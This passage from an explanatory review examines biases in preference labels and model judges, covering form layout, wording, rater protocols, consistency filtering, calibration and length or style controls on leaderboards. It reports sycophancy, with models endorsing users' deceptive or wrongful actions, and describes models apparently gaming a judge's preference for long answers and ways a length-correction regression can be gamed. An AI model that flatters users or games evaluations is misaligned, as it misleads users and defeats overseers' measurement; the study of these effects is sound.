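| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

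The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. One possible reason is that an unticked box can mean either "no" or "I didn't think about it", whereas a separate screen makes the person decide. Another is acquiescence, because being asked whether a tweet contains hate speech encourages people to say yes. A reversed question, such as whether the tweet is free of hate speech, would have helped to separate these explanations.

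The researchers then trained a separate BERT model, a small language model from 2018, on the labels from each layout. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For offensive language, the majority labels from the four split-screen layouts agreed with one another at 0.70 to 0.74, and with those from the single screen at 0.63 to 0.66. The split-screen models' predictions agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90, but with the single-screen model's at only 0.68 to 0.75. Training seems to have averaged out much of the random error in the labels, but not the effect of the layout. The hate speech models showed no such gap between the split-screen and single-screen layouts.

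The single-screen model was also the least accurate at predicting offensive-language labels, including those collected on the single screen. That suggests the layout made those labels noisier as well as less frequent. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is the most common layout because it needs the fewest clicks. The annotators did not choose between two answers, but preference datasets often include separate ratings or safety labels, which a developer could collect on any of these screens.

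Raters also react to how a prompt is phrased. Ghafouri and colleagues asked 15 people to rate the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts, where each pair made the same request in different words. On a scale from 1 to 100, the average rating shifted by 17.7 points between versions, and the difference was statistically significant for one of the two pairs. The result is fragile because only two participants (about 13%) changed their ratings by 15 points or more on either pair. For the average to reach 17.7, those two must have shifted by at least 35 points on average, even if everyone else shifted by nearly 15.

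Their analysis of an existing dataset, PluriHarms, is more informative. About 90 people rated two versions of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls. One version, which mentioned "ignoring alarms", averaged 79.6 out of 100 for harm, and the other averaged 64.7. For a pair of questions about finding weaknesses in software, more than a fifth of raters changed their score by over 30 points, but the averages were only 1.1 points apart because the individual changes mostly cancelled out. The reactor wording moved raters in the same direction, so collecting more ratings would not have removed the difference.

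A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and someone could reasonably find the first reactor request more alarming. In any case, the wording varied in the prompts under review, so balancing the rater's question would not help. To reduce this kind of effect, a developer could collect labels for several paraphrases of each prompt.

### Whether model judges have the same habits

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested nine language models, including versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, for five known human response biases. They adapted questions from an American opinion survey to provoke these biases, which included acquiescence and the tendency to respond differently to "forbid" and "not allow". No model matched the human pattern on all five. Every model also changed its answers significantly in response to spelling errors or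 scrambled letters, which hardly affect people. Models trained with human feedback were generally less sensitive than their base versions to the changes that bias people, but more sensitive to the typos.

Braun tested five models from 2024 and early 2025 for acquiescence, using legal texts. Each question had a neutral form with two named options, such as "valid" and "void", and versions that asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with the first option. In English, when asked whether they agreed, the models answered "no" more often than their answers to the neutral form would predict, so they did not lean toward agreement. Braun concluded that they favour the word "no" whatever it means.

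The published counts support a different conclusion. Under neutral wording, GPT-4o chose the first option 63% of the time. If its answers had been consistent, it would have said "no" to "Do you agree?" in 37% of cases and "no" to "Do you disagree?" in 63%. Instead, it said "no" to the first question in 58% of cases and to the second in 43%. Both differences are in the direction of rejecting the statement, and the other four models erred in the same directions. Braun compared the 43% with 37%, the neutral share for the second option, but answering "no" to "Do you disagree?" means choosing the first option, so the correct comparison is with 63%.

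On this reading, the models tended to disagree regardless of content, at least in English. Results in German and Polish followed no clear pattern. A balanced scale would cancel this tendency as well as it cancels acquiescence, since b can be negative. But the size and direction of the bias may vary with the model and the language, so a developer can't apply a correction estimated from human surveys.

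Newer models remain sensitive to wording in other ways. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem that set individual interest against the group's. They chose a given option 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% in the other, but the task was a decision under risk, which has little in common with judging an answer. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) found that the words "more" and "less" can push models toward errors in a particular direction, even in simple numerical comparisons with a correct answer. In a test closer to preference labelling, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two model judges differently phrased but equivalent instructions. The preferred answer changed for several of the ten questions, which are too few to estimate how often this happens.

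### Reversed items on a judge's checklist

Many developers now give a model judge a list of criteria and ask whether an answer meets each one. Some criteria describe faults, so an answer that meets them loses points. These criteria have the form of reverse-keyed items, but designers include them to penalize faults, not to cancel a judge's tendency to answer "yes". They would cancel it only if the points for merits and faults were balanced. A judge that answers "yes" 10 percentage points too often on every item adds 0.6 points to the average score if eight points are available for merits and two are deducted for faults, but adds nothing if there are five points for each.

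Judges need careful instructions to score reverse-keyed items in the right direction. The template in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) specifies that a good answer should get "false" for an undesirable criterion. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark for legal tasks, covers the same point in several paragraphs of its prompt and warns that a negative criterion may mention good qualities only to explain what went wrong.

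Researchers can also mishandle reversed questions when they process the verdicts. An early version of *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for sensitivity to phrasing, asked whether a response contained factual errors, so "no" was the favourable verdict. This question made every judge appear to change its verdict at nearly the same rate. The designers traced the problem to their labelling convention and removed reversed questions. They acknowledge that removing them can only make judges look more consistent, because reversed questions are among the hardest.

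Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested what a judge does when a criterion changes to its opposite. They used 1,000 medical conversations and a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B. The verdict was supposed to change every time, but it changed in only 16.8% of cases for answers written by one model and 32.2% for answers written by another. Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been correct, since an answer that never mentions aspirin fails both "recommends aspirin" and "advises against aspirin". But when the researchers kept the criterion and replaced an answer written to meet it with one written to violate it, the same judge's verdict changed as expected in only 37.7% of pairs.

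A judge that gives the same verdict to a criterion and its opposite is like the rater who overlooked the "not". On a balanced checklist, its verdicts cancel and every answer gets a middling score. This hides differences in quality, but it also keeps the judge's habit from favouring any answer. On a checklist with only regular items, the same judge's scores would look informative.

Stronger models handle negation much better. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) wrote 12 criteria for emotional-support conversations, each in an affirmative and a negated form with the same meaning, so the verdict should not change. Six low-cost models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Sonnet 5.5, changed their verdicts in 12.1% of cases with English criteria and 14.1% with Korean ones. Part of this is ordinary randomness, since most of the models also gave slightly different verdicts when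 asked the same question again. On a set of short test dialogues in Korean, a larger model, Claude Opus 5.5, changed its verdict in no cases with English criteria and 3.5% with Korean ones. Model size may not be the only reason, because the larger model could also reason at greater length before answering, and Claude had drafted all the test materials.

A judge can understand a conversation and still get the verdict wrong. In one of the errors, the criterion required the counsellor to end with a summary, and its negated Korean version said that the counsellor does not finish the final turn without summarizing. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarized, but then marked the criterion as violated. Han and Kim recommend stating requirements affirmatively where possible, at least in Korean, and checking negated or conditional criteria for consistency across judges before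 using them.

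## Rater guidelines, training and consistency checks

Guidelines tell raters what should count for or against an answer. They are meant to change a rater's own standards, which varying the order of the answers or the wording of the question does not do. They could therefore reduce even a sincere liking for length or formatting, if raters can follow them. Developers usually combine guidelines with training and with checks on whether raters give the same answer when they see the same question again.

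### A published rating protocol

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, published the full instructions they gave to 16 raters. The raters had to choose the better of two long research reports that AI systems had written for the same query. Every rater had at least a master's degree and had passed a screening interview.

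Each rater began with a calibration round of 20 practice pairs for which the researchers had already agreed on the better report. A rater had to match at least 16 of their choices (80%) and then pass a follow-up discussion with the lead rater. Someone guessing would match that many less than 1% of the time, so the test screens out people who aren't trying. It is less reliable at separating adequate raters from good ones. A rater who would match the researchers on 70% of all pairs has a 24% chance of reaching the pass mark, and one who would match them on 80% has a 37% chance of missing it.

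The guidelines set out four criteria: whether the report answers the question, how useful it is, how complete it is and how coherent it is. Each criterion comes with examples of good and bad signs. Raters make an overall judgment, but when the criteria conflict they give priority in that order, so a fluent report that misses the question should lose. They read both reports in full before comparing them and write a short reason for their choice. Raters are expected to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair, and the researchers flag any comparison finished in under three. At least three raters judge each pair, and the majority decides.

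The software randomizes which report comes first and hides the systems' names, so raters don't have to resist a preference for one side or one company. For length, formatting and the number of citations, Lv and colleagues instead rely on warnings in the guidelines. Raters are instructed to count padding against a report, to consider headings and bold text only if they improve coherence or relevance, and to check whether citations support the claims beside them. These warnings work only if raters notice the influence and set it aside.

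To monitor raters afterwards, the researchers hide pairs with known answers among the real ones, at a rate of 5%. Anyone who scores below 80% on them "across a sliding window of 50 items" stops work and retrains. This check is weaker than it sounds under either reading of the window. If the window means any 50 pairs, it contains only two or three with known answers. If it means 50 pairs with known answers, an average rater would fill it about once in the whole project, since three judgments on each of 5,000 queries come to roughly 940 pairs per rater. The hidden pairs also come from the calibration set, so a rater may remember the answer.

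The calibration round also passes on the researchers' tastes. If the researchers favoured neatly formatted reports when they agreed on the practice answers, raters who share that taste will pass more easily. Lv and colleagues used the protocol to collect training data, not to test it, so their results don't show whether raters who read the warning about length chose fewer long reports.

### An experiment on instructions and tools

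Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, came closer to such a test. They started with a reward model trained on an existing dataset and had the same raters label three more sets of pairs, each under different conditions. They then measured how much each set improved the reward model's average score on standard benchmarks.

| What the raters had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
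| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The same, plus task attributes and a guideline for each pair | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | +3.2 |

A language model wrote the attributes and guidelines in the third row. For each pair, it described the type of task, whether there was an objective answer, how controversial the topic was, what qualities the user probably wanted, and how to decide between the answers. Under the full protocol, raters also had to use a search engine for factual questions and have a language model run any code. They could consult AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves.

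The three sets of pairs had similar mixes of tasks. Before the experiment, the researchers trained a reward model on each set and found that the scores differed by up to 0.6 points, so a difference between the sets could explain the 0.4-point gain from bare labelling. The attributes and guidelines added 0.7 points, barely more than that difference. The last step added 2.1 points, which is much harder to explain by differences between the sets. The same raters worked on all three sets, which rules out differences in skill between groups, but practice on one set could have improved their work on the next.

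On this evidence, being able to check the answers helped raters more than being told what to value. Liu and colleagues report only an average score for each condition, so their results don't show whether bias fell. A rater with a search engine can discover that a confident answer is false, which makes the labels more accurate even if the rater likes long answers as much as before. Tools may still remove some biases indirectly, such as the preference for assertive answers over factual ones that Kaufmann and colleagues cite.

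The finished Skywork models are less biased toward attractive style than their predecessors. In RM-Bench's hard condition, where the worse answer has the more appealing style, the older 8-billion-parameter model chose correctly 49.3% of the time and the new one 86.5%. But the new model was trained on 26 million pairs, most of which no person had reviewed, so the improvement can't be credited to the rater guidelines.

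A developer could give the same pairs of answers to two random groups of raters, warn only one group about length, and compare how often each group chooses the longer answer. This would measure the effect of the warning directly, without training a reward model.

Human labels can also serve as guidelines for a model judge. Liu and colleagues found that labels from model judges alone improved the reward model by only 0.1 points. Adding similar pairs with human labels to the judges' prompt as examples improved it by another 0.9 points. The examples give the judges a standard to imitate, including any bias in the human labels.

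### Repeated items, reworded items and attention checks

Survey researchers test whether an answer reflects a real opinion by asking the question again. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers repeat 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so the rater is less likely to remember the first answer. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. For important datasets, they also suggest wording the question two ways for 10 to 15% of items. "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" make a valid pair, but adding "and complete" to one version would change the question.

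A rater who changes their answer to an identical item may have had no opinion in the first place, but one who is steady on repeats and reacts to the wording may be forming an opinion from whatever the wording emphasises, as in the reactor example from the previous section. Attention checks are cruder items with an obvious answer or instruction, and they catch raters who aren't reading.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used attention checks and repeat judgments. Its 87 participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored personal information. The researchers dropped 151 of 972 judgments (16%) because of failed attention checks, incomplete answers or other irregularities. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of their pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer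 as before in 51 cases (68%).

Labels with this much inconsistency can still be useful. The scale included "about the same", so some of the other 24 cases may be ties rather than reversals. Even if all 24 were reversals, 68% is the agreement rate to expect from raters who choose their favourite 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that choices vary in this way. Averaging many labels from such raters still gives the right answer, although any single label is unreliable.

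Participants who had first called an answer "much better" chose it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". The researchers therefore evaluated their models only on the "much better" pairs. The gap could easily be chance with so few comparisons, although it is plausible that strong preferences are steadier. The 68% figure may not apply to ordinary preference labels, because it comes from ten people who were each judging the use of their own personal information.

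The study also suggests that individual raters are hard to judge this way. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater. With 20 repeats, a rater whose true agreement rate is 68% will often score between 58% and 78%, and someone choosing at random between two answers will often score between 39% and 61%. A cutoff strict enough to remove most of the guessers would also remove many ordinary raters.

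A more basic problem is that a rater can be consistently biased. Someone who always chooses the longer answer will pass every retest. Suppose 20 of 100 raters do this, while the other 80 judge each pair on its merits and choose the answer they prefer 80% of the time. On pairs of equal quality, the careful raters split evenly, so the longer answer wins 60% of comparisons. If the developer keeps only the 50 most consistent raters, all 20 who go by length remain, and the longer answer wins 70%. This filtering roughly doubles the reward gap in favour of length, from 0.41 to 0.85.

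### What filtering removes

Ghafouri and colleagues use PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings described earlier, to argue for filtering. Its raters did not score the same prompt twice, so the researchers defined consistency by topic. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random selections of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores varied about as much within a theme as they did overall, and a lower ratio counts as more consistent.

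The less consistent half of the raters were also 13 points more lenient. The paper's abstract presents this gap as the effect of filtering, but removing them would raise the overall average by only 6.6 points.

The paper's other headline figure, that filtering reverses the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts, should also be read with care. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict. Compared with draws from all the raters, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when only from the less consistent half. These counts add up to 28, which would be 18.6% of a dataset of about 150 prompts. If that is how the figure arose, removing the less consistent half changed about 11% of the verdicts. Drawing from a random half of the raters would have been a useful baseline, since some verdicts near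 the midpoint could change whichever half is used.

Raters can also appear inconsistent on this measure because they distinguish between mild and serious cases. A rater who gives a mild privacy question 10 points and a plan for stalking someone 95 will have widely scattered scores within the theme, while one who gives every privacy prompt 80 will look perfectly consistent. The lenient raters may therefore have been careless, or they may have been judging case by case.

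The main objection to filtering is that it may discard people whose views are real but unsettled, or merely unusual. Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this objection. They describe consistency as a matter of degree, and suggest giving unsteady ratings less weight as an alternative to deleting them. They regard a preference for one answer in 75% of contexts as weak, but say it can be worth training on. A person with a firm minority view should pass a consistency test, because the test compares each rater's answers with one another, not with the majority's. Ghafouri and colleagues would keep such views and use methods that represent disagreement instead of averaging it away.

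They also found that age, education, income, politics and other traits explained very little of the variation in consistency, so filtering would probably not exclude a particular demographic group. But the strong negative correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm rating (−0.65) suggests that it would exclude a point of view. The researchers treat the correlation as evidence that inconsistent ratings are biased, but it could equally mean that their measure penalizes more lenient raters.

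Their separate analysis of PRISM, a dataset with true repeats, gives better support for some filtering. They examined 44 cases in which a rater had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that the rater had no real opinion in 25 cases, formed one on the spot in 14, was confused about the task in four, and had a genuine but unsettled view in only one. The 25 included all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk. The classification depends on the researchers' judgment of which preferences are plausible, but it is hard to see what opinion could lead someone to score the same greeting at both 10 and 100. Removing small talk from the dataset would eliminate those 18 cases without removing any raters.

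Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether filtering out raters improves a reward model. Until someone tests this, giving inconsistent ratings less weight seems safer than removing raters. A developer who does remove raters should check which opinions are lost as a result.

### Auditing changes in a rater's state

Working conditions could gradually alter the judgments of a whole team of raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for what they call a rater state shift, a lasting change in someone's emotions, attention or self-regulation caused by working conditions. A retest, which compares a rater's answers at two moments, would miss the shift if both answers came after it. Measuring agreement between raters would also miss it if they all worked under the same strain.

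The audit would check whether raters' preferences drift during a working session or over several months, particularly on distressing topics, and whether several raters change at the same time. It would have to account for ordinary causes of drift, such as new guidelines, a different mix of prompts or a new model writing the answers. Outside researchers could run part of the audit on datasets that include time stamps and rater identities. But testing one of the main predictions, that raters come to prefer unconditional reassurance the longer they are exposed to distressing content, requires records that only the companies have.

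This is still a hypothesis, because the evidence that such work causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence of a shift among preference raters. Ordinary tiredness is a simpler version of the same problem, and many developers could limit it as Lv and colleagues do, by capping raters at 30 pairs a day and four hours of continuous work.

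### Matching a judge's probabilities to human opinion

"Calibration" has two meanings in this field. A calibration round teaches raters a common standard, which should reduce disagreement. Calibrating a model judge instead means training it to output probabilities that reflect how much people disagree. If 70% of people prefer answer B, a calibrated judge gives B a probability of 70%, whereas a judge trained only to pick the winner outputs B without a probability.

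In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models to do this. In their most successful method, the judge states a probability p that B is better and receives a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if a rater chose B and 0 if the rater chose A. This reward, based on the Brier score, is highest on average when p matches the share of raters who prefer B. If that share is 70%, always reporting 70% earns an average of 0.79, while always reporting 100% earns 0.70. The judge can therefore learn the spread of opinion from many different pairs, even if each has only one label.

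With 50,000 labels, the researchers could collect one label on each of 50,000 prompts or ten on each of 5,000. Training on the single labels with the Brier reward gave more accurate probabilities than ordinary training on the averages of ten. The training methods also differed, so the greater variety of prompts may not be the only reason.

Compared with asking the same models for a probability after some reasoning, training reduced the typical gap between the judge's probability and the actual share of votes from 33 to 28 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B, and from 40 to 30 for Qwen-2.5-7B. On a narrower test of whether, for example, answers given a 70% chance win 70% of the time, the average error fell from 0.169 to 0.102 for Qwen but did not improve for Gemma (0.087 before and 0.088 after).

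Training also made the judges less sensitive to order. Gemma gave the same verdict in both orders on 89% of pairs, up from 81%, and Qwen did so on 90%, up from 64%. Li and colleagues credit their training objective, but they also included a swapped copy of every training pair, which could account for much of the improvement.

The "votes" in this study came from another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which played a different person each time, so the judges learned to match simulated opinion. Li and colleagues also tested them on 1,000 pairs labelled by human experts. The trained Gemma judge agreed with the majority of three experts 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. This shows that the judge can often predict the majority, but it doesn't show whether its probabilities match the spread of human opinion.

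Even a perfectly calibrated judge would reproduce any bias that people share, and pass it on to a reward model trained on its labels.

### Flattery that looks like quality

Guidelines work best when raters have misunderstood the task. They are less likely to help when raters understand it and sincerely see a fault as a merit, as many people do with flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal behaviour. Cheng and colleagues use "sycophancy" to mean excessive agreement, flattery and validation of any kind, not just agreement with a false belief.

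In one of their examples, described by the technology news site The Decoder, a person had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was wrong. The most popular human reply on Reddit explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o told the person that they had done nothing wrong, praised their intention to clean up, and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

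In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with someone else, but they still trusted and preferred the sycophantic models. In an earlier version of the paper, with two experiments and 1,604 participants, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated the sycophantic answers 0.63 points higher for quality and rated themselves 0.82 points more likely to use the assistant again.

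The higher quality ratings make this hard to fix with instructions. Telling raters to ignore their feelings and choose the better answer won't help if the flattering answer seems better to them. A guideline could name undeserved praise as a fault, as Lv and colleagues do with padding, but the rater would still have to recognise that the praise was undeserved. In the park example, that means deciding the user was in the wrong.

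Trained raters may be less susceptible to praise and agreement than the participants in these experiments, some of whom were discussing conflicts from their own lives. A paid rater usually reads a conversation between an assistant and a stranger, so has less reason to enjoy the praise. People judging answers to their own questions, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, are probably more susceptible. Guidelines are also harder to justify for these users, because a developer who tells them to discount agreement is no longer asking what they prefer.

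## Controlling for length and style when comparing models

When raters sincerely prefer long answers, a developer can keep their verdicts unchanged and correct for length afterwards. Several public leaderboards that rank models by how often their answers win use regression to estimate how much length contributes to winning. They then calculate how the models would rank without that contribution. The same method works for formatting, tone and anything else a program can measure in every answer.

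### Setting the length difference to zero

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, a model judge compares the tested model's answer with one from a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. The designers randomized the order of the answers but did not control for length, because human raters in their data also preferred long answers. As a result, the benchmark was easy to game once it became a public leaderboard, because a model could raise its win rate a lot just by writing longer answers.

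Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression with three terms to the judge's verdicts:

P(tested model wins) = sigmoid(θ + φ · tanh(d) + ψ · g)

- θ is the strength of the tested model relative to the baseline.
- d is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the effect of length on the verdicts about this model. The tanh function makes extra length count for less and less. It turns a difference of one standard deviation into 0.76 and a difference of two into 0.96.
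- g is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ is how strongly the tested model's results depend on that difficulty.

The researchers estimated g once from all the models on the leaderboard and the other values separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the older scores. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set d to zero, which removes the length term, and averaged the resulting probabilities over the 805 instructions. The result still behaves like a win rate, in that a model scores 50% against itself and two models' win rates against each other add up to 100%.

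The adjustment changed some models' scores and ranks considerably. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. The biggest losses in rank were among open models trained with RLHF. One of these, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. This fits the suspicion that developers of open models had been exploiting the judge's preference for longer answers, but it doesn't prove they did so on purpose.

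Dubois and colleagues tested how easily length could still sway the result by telling six models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. The table gives the win rates (%) for three of them.

| Model | Measure | Told to be concise | No instruction | Told to give detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| | Length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
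| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| | Length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Raw | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| | Length-controlled | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |

Across the six models, the standard deviation of a model's three scores fell from 26% of their average to 10%. For Mixtral, the effect of the instruction almost disappeared. But GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers still scored 41.9% against its ordinary ones after the adjustment, whereas a perfect correction for length alone would give 50%. Either the concise answers left out things the judge wanted or the regression did not capture the whole effect of length, and this test can't show which.

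The best-known result for length control is that it raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. The improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena did not adjust its own ranking for length at the time, and its voters liked long answers too. If AlpacaEval's judge and the voters had liked length equally, adjusting only one ranking for it should have reduced the agreement between them. Most likely, the judge's preference for length was stronger than the voters', or some models had learned to exploit it. The higher correlation is therefore good evidence that the raw benchmark overrated long answers, but it doesn't show that the adjusted benchmark measures quality alone.

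The regression can be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut a set of GPT-4 answers down to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. Without a penalty on large values of φ, the regression attributed the losses to the answers' shortness and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. A mild penalty reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. A simpler method, which averages the win rates on longer and shorter answers, was far more vulnerable. Truncation raised its score by 40.8 points, and its results correlated with Chatbot Arena at only 0.95.

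AlpacaEval itself seems less prominent than it was. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 20 benchmarks to test chat models that AI agents had trained. These included Arena-Hard and WildBench, in which a model judge also rates chat answers, but not AlpacaEval. One list can't establish how many developers still use it. The regression has lasted longer because leaderboards based on human votes adopted it.

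### Style coefficients for human votes

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, using one strength, β, for each language model instead of a score for each answer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group that then ran the site, added a term for style:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

For length, z is the standardized value of (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B). Length is counted in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional, so before standardization a 20-token gap is 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. The numbers of headers, lists and bold passages each have their own z and γ.

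Suppose model A always writes 600 tokens, model B always writes 200, and A wins 60% of the votes between them. The proportional difference in length is 400/800, or 0.5. If the standard deviation of this measure over all comparisons is 0.25, z is 2. With γ at 0.25, length adds 0.50 to the log-odds of a vote for A. A win rate of 60% corresponds to log-odds of 0.41, so the difference in strength is 0.41 − 0.50 = −0.09. With answers of equal length, A would win only 48% of the votes. On the usual leaderboard scale, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds, A goes from 70 points ahead of B to 16 points behind.

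The value of γ matters a great deal here. It has to be estimated from comparisons between other models whose answers vary in length, because the lengths of A's and B's answers never vary. The adjustment assumes that long answers help a model that always writes them as much as one that writes them occasionally.

In LMSYS's 2024 data, the coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. A one-standard-deviation lead in length therefore raised the odds of winning by 28%, and the same lead in lists raised them by 3%. Each coefficient depends on which other features are in the regression. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists.

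Controlling for all four features dropped two small models from a tie for 6th place, Grok-2-mini to 18th and GPT-4o-mini to 11th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji count and tone to the regression. A language model classified the tone of each answer on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The coefficient for length was 0.238, almost the same as the year before. The other coefficients were much smaller, at 0.029 for headers, 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral tone and −0.043 for a negative tone. Emojis had practically no effect once tone was included. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which has a more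 neutral style, rose.

The raw win rates by tone show larger differences, but they also reflect which models write cheerfully and how long their answers are. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them and are disappointed when it holds back.

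Of Arena's published controls, tone is the closest to flattery, but the two are not very similar. An answer can agree with a user's false belief in a calm, factual tone, or enthusiastically tell the user that they are wrong.

### When Arena applies the adjustment

Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. On 26 August 2025, Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that the ranking of models with web search would go back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, because style affected search answers differently from ordinary chat and Arena wanted to study those effects first. The entry gives no figures. The effects may differ because a long search answer often contains more sources, which many people using search want. Huang and colleagues also left search comparisons out of their ratings, because citations change the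 style of an answer. Arena now publishes the text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control.

Arena also uses the regression to correct for biases unrelated to the answer itself. In May 2026 it began to count votes that users cast in the middle of an ordinary chat. It found that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation, so it added a term for each bias. These corrections are easier to justify than style control, because position doesn't affect an answer's quality, whereas length might.

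### Length, formatting and waiting time in another leaderboard

Other leaderboards have found similar preferences. SEAL Showdown, which belongs to the training-data supplier Scale AI, shows users two answers in the middle of a normal conversation, one from the model they were already using and one from a rival. According to the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These two rates probably describe the same kind of comparison from opposite sides, with ties making up the remaining 13%. If so, the longer answer won about 77% of the votes that weren't ties.

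A gap of 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 English words, so these are extreme cases. Huang and colleagues cover a wider range of length differences. In the first round of their experiment, the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

Scale AI's users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. The company suggests that people may associate a longer wait with more careful thought. Its regression includes terms for length, Markdown formatting, loading time and whether the model was the one already in use. The table shows how each style control changed the ranks of five of the 13 models. Models too close to separate can share a rank.

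| Model | No style control | Loading time | Length | Formatting | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The case for adjusting differs from model to model. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text through the interface that Scale AI used, so its rank without style control partly reflected a technical detail of the test, and correcting for formatting seems fair. The case is harder for Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking, which fell from 2nd to 7th when Scale AI controlled for loading time alone. It was slow because it reasoned before answering, and Scale AI found that this reasoning helped on difficult prompts. If voters liked its answers because they were better, controlling for loading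 time would remove some of the benefit of the reasoning along with any bias towards slow answers.

### Length as a carrier of content

The same objection applies to length, and it is the main problem with this family of methods. Nobody assigned the lengths at random, and longer answers are often more complete. The regression can only measure how often longer answers win, so γ combines the effect of padding with the effect of the useful content that made the answer long. Failures such as refusals can also affect γ. A refusal is usually short and usually loses, so each one makes brevity look like more of a disadvantage than it is for a model that answers properly in few words.

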